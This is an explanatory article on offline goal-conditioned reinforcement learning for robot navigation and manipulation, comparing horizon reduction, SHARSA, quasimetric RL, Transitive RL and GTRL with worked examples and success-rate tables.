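Scripted robots generated up to a billion moves per task, 1,000 times as many as usual. The learners received exact positions instead of camera images, and the data covered every skill the test goals required. On task versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, standard methods generally improved with more data, so the scripts and code were probably sound.

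The standard methods stalled on the hard versions. SAC+BC, the best of them on the easier versions, learns values with one-step backups and keeps the robot close to the recorded actions. Its success rate on the 20-button puzzle was 17% with a million moves, 19% with 10 million, 19% with 100 million and 16% with a billion. It usually reached the first of the five test goals and never reached the other four. A network 35 times as large, with 591 million parameters and eight days of training, still didn't master the tasks.

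Shortening the horizon helped much more. One way is to back up values 25 or 50 steps at a time. Another is to split the policy in two, so that one part picks a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and the other moves the robot there. Splitting the policy can help even when the values are perfect, because the right next move towards a distant goal depends on the layout of the whole maze. SHARSA, the method Park and colleagues propose, does both. It samples 32 plausible subgoals from a model that imitates the data and picks the one with the highest value. Double SHARSA also chooses individual moves this way. The table gives success rates in per cent with 100 million moves.

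| Task | One-step backups | Multi-step backups | Subgoals, imitation only | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 26 | 36 | 22 |
| 20-button puzzle | 19 | 71 | 6 | 96 | 94 |
| 24-button puzzle | 14 | 21 | 4 | 64 | 72 |
| Giant maze | 36 | 91 | 27 | 53 | 68 |

The first two columns give the cleanest comparison, because their networks and training objectives differ only in the length of the backup. Longer backups alone beat both versions of SHARSA in the maze, but achieved nothing on the cubes without subgoals. More data didn't always help, since SHARSA's success rate on the cubes fell from 36% to 21% when the data grew to a billion moves.

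### What a short segment leaves out

Multi-step backups can overestimate distances because they count every step the recorded robot took, even if it needed fewer. If it took 50 steps over a stretch that needs 20, the backup counts all 50. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these methods assume nearly optimal behaviour within short segments.

Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that shortening the horizon can also discard information that no amount of data can restore. In their simplest example, an agent chooses left or right and then follows a corridor of more than H steps. Going left leads to a reward of 1, and going right leads to 0. If the learner sees only H-step segments from inside the corridor, they all look the same, so it can't tell which choice was better.

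In another example, each greedy move earns 1, but making even one leads to a large penalty at the end. With H = 25 and a penalty of 100, an always-greedy policy collects 26 and then loses 100, for a total of −74, while a patient policy gets 0. A learner that counts only the rewards within a segment will choose the greedy policy.

Both examples depend on strong assumptions. The multi-step backups in the horizon experiments account for what happens after a segment ends by adding the estimated value of the state reached there. In the greedy example, that state could record whether the agent had ever been greedy, and the penalty would then pass back from segment to segment. The corridor example works only because the learner never sees the first choice, or anything in the later states that depends on it. The argument is therefore a reason to be careful about cutting recordings into pieces and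 hiding part of the state, but it doesn't prove that long backups lose information.

### Searching over learned distances

If a network estimates short distances well but long ones badly, a planner can calculate long distances by adding short ones. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine did this in *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019). Their network estimates the distance between each pair of states from the agent's past experience, and the agent discards pairs that are too far apart for the estimate to be reliable. A shortest-path search over the remaining pairs gives a list of waypoints, and the learned policy only has to get from each waypoint to the next. A trip of 1,000 steps might become 20 legs of 50 steps, and adding their estimated lengths introduces no further error.

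The weakness is that a shortest-path search favors underestimated distances. If the network estimates that two points on opposite sides of a wall are only 5 steps apart, the search will plan routes through the wall.

Other methods change the network instead, so that its distances always obey the triangle inequality:

d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g)

The landmark estimates for A* rely on the same inequality, in which w is any intermediate state. Quasimetric RL, which Wang, Torralba and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a network that satisfies the inequality whatever its parameters are. The network can still make the way there longer than the way back, as on a one-way street. Training makes the distances as large as possible while keeping the distance across each observed move no larger than that move's cost. When each move has only one possible outcome, this gives the true cost-to-go, J, because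 J is the largest function that satisfies all these limits. A consistent A* estimate never exceeds J for the same reason.

The results depend heavily on the task. In tests reported in *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025), Quasimetric RL reached the goal in 3% of trials in a giant maze and never solved either of two large puzzles.

### Joining two halves

Transitive RL turns the triangle inequality into an update. Since V = γ^d, adding distances means multiplying values:

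V(s,g) ← max over w of V(s,w) × V(w,g)

The update starts from a value of 1 at the goal and γ for any state one step away from it. After one round, the values are right for goals up to 2 steps away, after two rounds up to 4, and after three up to 8. The range doubles each round because a shortest route of up to 8 steps, for example, has a midpoint at most 4 steps from either end. In the best case, a goal T steps away needs about log₂ T rounds, so a goal 1,000 steps away needs 10 rounds instead of 1,000.

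The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with distance, but the number of joins, each of which can add error, grows linearly. A value for a goal 1,024 steps away takes 1,023 joins, about half of which join two single steps. If every join left the value 0.5% too high, the total error would be as large as with one-step backups. Accuracy on short segments therefore matters most, and Park and colleagues give these segments more weight in training.

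The maximum over w also causes errors, because with thousands of possible midpoints, some will have values that are far too high. Earlier versions of the update mostly worked only in two-dimensional mazes and grids. Transitive RL takes midpoints only from the recorded path that connects s to g. It also replaces the maximum with a softer rule, which weights errors by 0.7 when the network's value is too low and by 0.3 when it is too high. For example, if half the targets are 0 and half are 1, the network learns a value of 0.7, while an average would give 0.5.

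Park and colleagues tested the method on three of the tasks from the horizon experiments, using the billion-move data sets. They compared it with one-step backups and a Monte Carlo method, which fits the number of steps the recorded robot took and so has no chain of backups. Success rates are in per cent.

| Task | One-step backups | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant maze | 3 | 79 | 79 |
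| 20-button puzzle | 19 | 47 | 97 |
| 24-button puzzle | 13 | 37 | 51 |

Multi-step backups did about as well as Transitive RL once Park and colleagues had tuned the backup length for each task, so Transitive RL's main practical advantage is that it doesn't need this tuning. Double SHARSA had reached 72% on the 24-button puzzle with the same amount of data, which suggests that better values don't make subgoals unnecessary.

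### When luck looks like skill

Transitive RL assumes that moves have certain outcomes. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, show what goes wrong otherwise. In their example, the only action in a state s leads to A or B with equal probability. The goal is 1 step from A and 10 steps from B, so the whole trip takes either 2 steps or 11. With γ = 0.99, the true value is

½ × 0.99² + ½ × 0.99¹¹ = 0.938

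which corresponds to a distance of 6.4 steps. (The average is 6.5, and the small difference is the discounted agent's taste for uncertain arrival times.) The midpoint update starts by giving every observed move a value of γ, including the move from s to A. Joining this to the step from A to the goal gives γ² = 0.980, or 2 steps.

More data doesn't help, because every further recording of a lucky trip only confirms that the move from s to A can happen. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the update converges to the length of the shortest route the agent could take if every random outcome were favorable. Bonet and Geffner deliberately computed the same optimistic distance as a starting estimate for their search, but then corrected it with the real probabilities, which the midpoint update never does. If s had a second action that always reached the goal in 5 steps, that action would be better,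 but the agent would choose the gamble.

The proof applies to the update that takes an exact maximum. Transitive RL's softer rule would do somewhat better here. If both outcomes are equally common in the data, it gives a value of about 0.955, equivalent to 4.6 steps, which is still a short enough distance to make the agent gamble.

Correcting the starting values alone would not be enough. The agent reaches A only half the time, so the right value for the move from s to A is ½γ. The best route through A or B then has a value of 0.49, which corresponds to 71 steps. That value is far too low because the value of a route through A excludes the cases where the agent lands in B, even though B also leads to the goal. A one-step backup can average over these outcomes, which joining two segments can't do. Its target is γ times the value of A half the time and γ times the value of B the other half,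 which averages to the correct 0.938.

GTRL therefore uses both updates. In half of its training examples, a recorded path connects the state to the goal, and GTRL takes the larger of the midpoint and one-step targets. In the other half, it draws goals from the whole data set and uses only the one-step target, with an ordinary average. This second half also provides targets for states and goals that don't appear on the same path, which Transitive RL never computes.

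GTRL makes one more correction. A goal taken from later in a recorded path reflects an outcome that has already happened, so goals near A appear only after lucky moves. GTRL multiplies the weight of such an example by

Q(s,a,g) / (γ V(s′,g))

the value averaged over all outcomes divided by the value after the one that occurred. If a goal can be reached only through A, its weight is ½.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested GTRL on 19 OGBench tasks. In four, teleporters sent the robot to one of three exits at random. In five "stitching" tasks, the recorded paths covered at most four cells of a maze, and the robot had to join up to eight of these paths. The other ten had deterministic outcomes and longer recordings. The table gives average success rates as percentages.

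| Tasks | Transitive RL | GTRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random teleports | 32.5 | 42.2 | 38.0 |
| Stitching | 9.8 | 35.2 | 24.8 |
| Certain outcomes | 55.2 | 72.7 | 53.5 |

GTRL's improvement over Transitive RL was smallest on the teleport tasks, the only ones with random outcomes, so most of the benefit seems to come from training on more state-goal pairs. Removing goals from outside the recorded path lowered success rates by up to 60.6 percentage points on the deterministic tasks and up to 20.1 on the teleport tasks. Chowdhury and colleagues also tuned three of GTRL's settings, including γ, for each task but left the other methods at existing defaults, which may account for part of GTRL's lead.

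Other methods won on five tasks:

- Quasimetric RL solved 84% of trials in a large stitching maze with a simple moving point, where no other method exceeded 34%.
- A contrastive method, which learns to tell states that followed on a recorded path from random ones, finished one point ahead in a teleport maze with a four-legged robot.
- IQL, which uses one-step backups, won 77% to 74% on a task where that robot dribbles a ball.
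- IQL also won 64% to 37% on moving two cubes.
- The Monte Carlo method won 98% to 93% on moving one cube.

GTRL is not guaranteed to find the right values. Chowdhury and colleagues prove only that its values lie between the value of the recorded behaviour and the optimistic value of the midpoint update. When no path connects a state to a goal, GTRL also uses only one-step backups, so errors can again build up over long distances.

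### What these methods optimise

The papers from 2025 and 2026 don't all have the same objective, though most describe the task as reaching the goal in the fewest steps.

| Work | What the agent optimises | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, combination lock | Total number of steps | 1 |
| Park and colleagues, hard robot tasks | Discounted goal reward | 0.999 |
| Park and colleagues, Transitive RL | γ^d, with certain moves | below 1 |
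| Nidadala and Guthi | Total reward over a fixed number of steps | 1 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Average of γ^T, where T may be random | 0.99 or 0.995 |

A reward for reaching the goal favours short routes only if it is discounted, so γ must be below 1. This reward also keeps every value between 0 and 1, as the cross-entropy loss requires. When each move has only one possible outcome, the choice of γ below 1 doesn't change which route is best and affects only how well the network can learn.

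In the teleport mazes, the discount also changes what the agent should do. One of the teleporter's three exits is a dead end. Suppose the other two are equally close to the goal. With γ = 0.99, a robot with perfect values would enter the teleporter if those two exits shortened its trip by more than about 40 steps, even though it would fail one time in three. With γ = 0.999, they would have to shorten the trip by more than about 405 steps. But the benchmark scores only whether the robot arrives within 1,000 steps. A robot that could walk to the goal in 500 steps would lower its average score by taking the teleporter, and better value estimates wouldn't prevent this.
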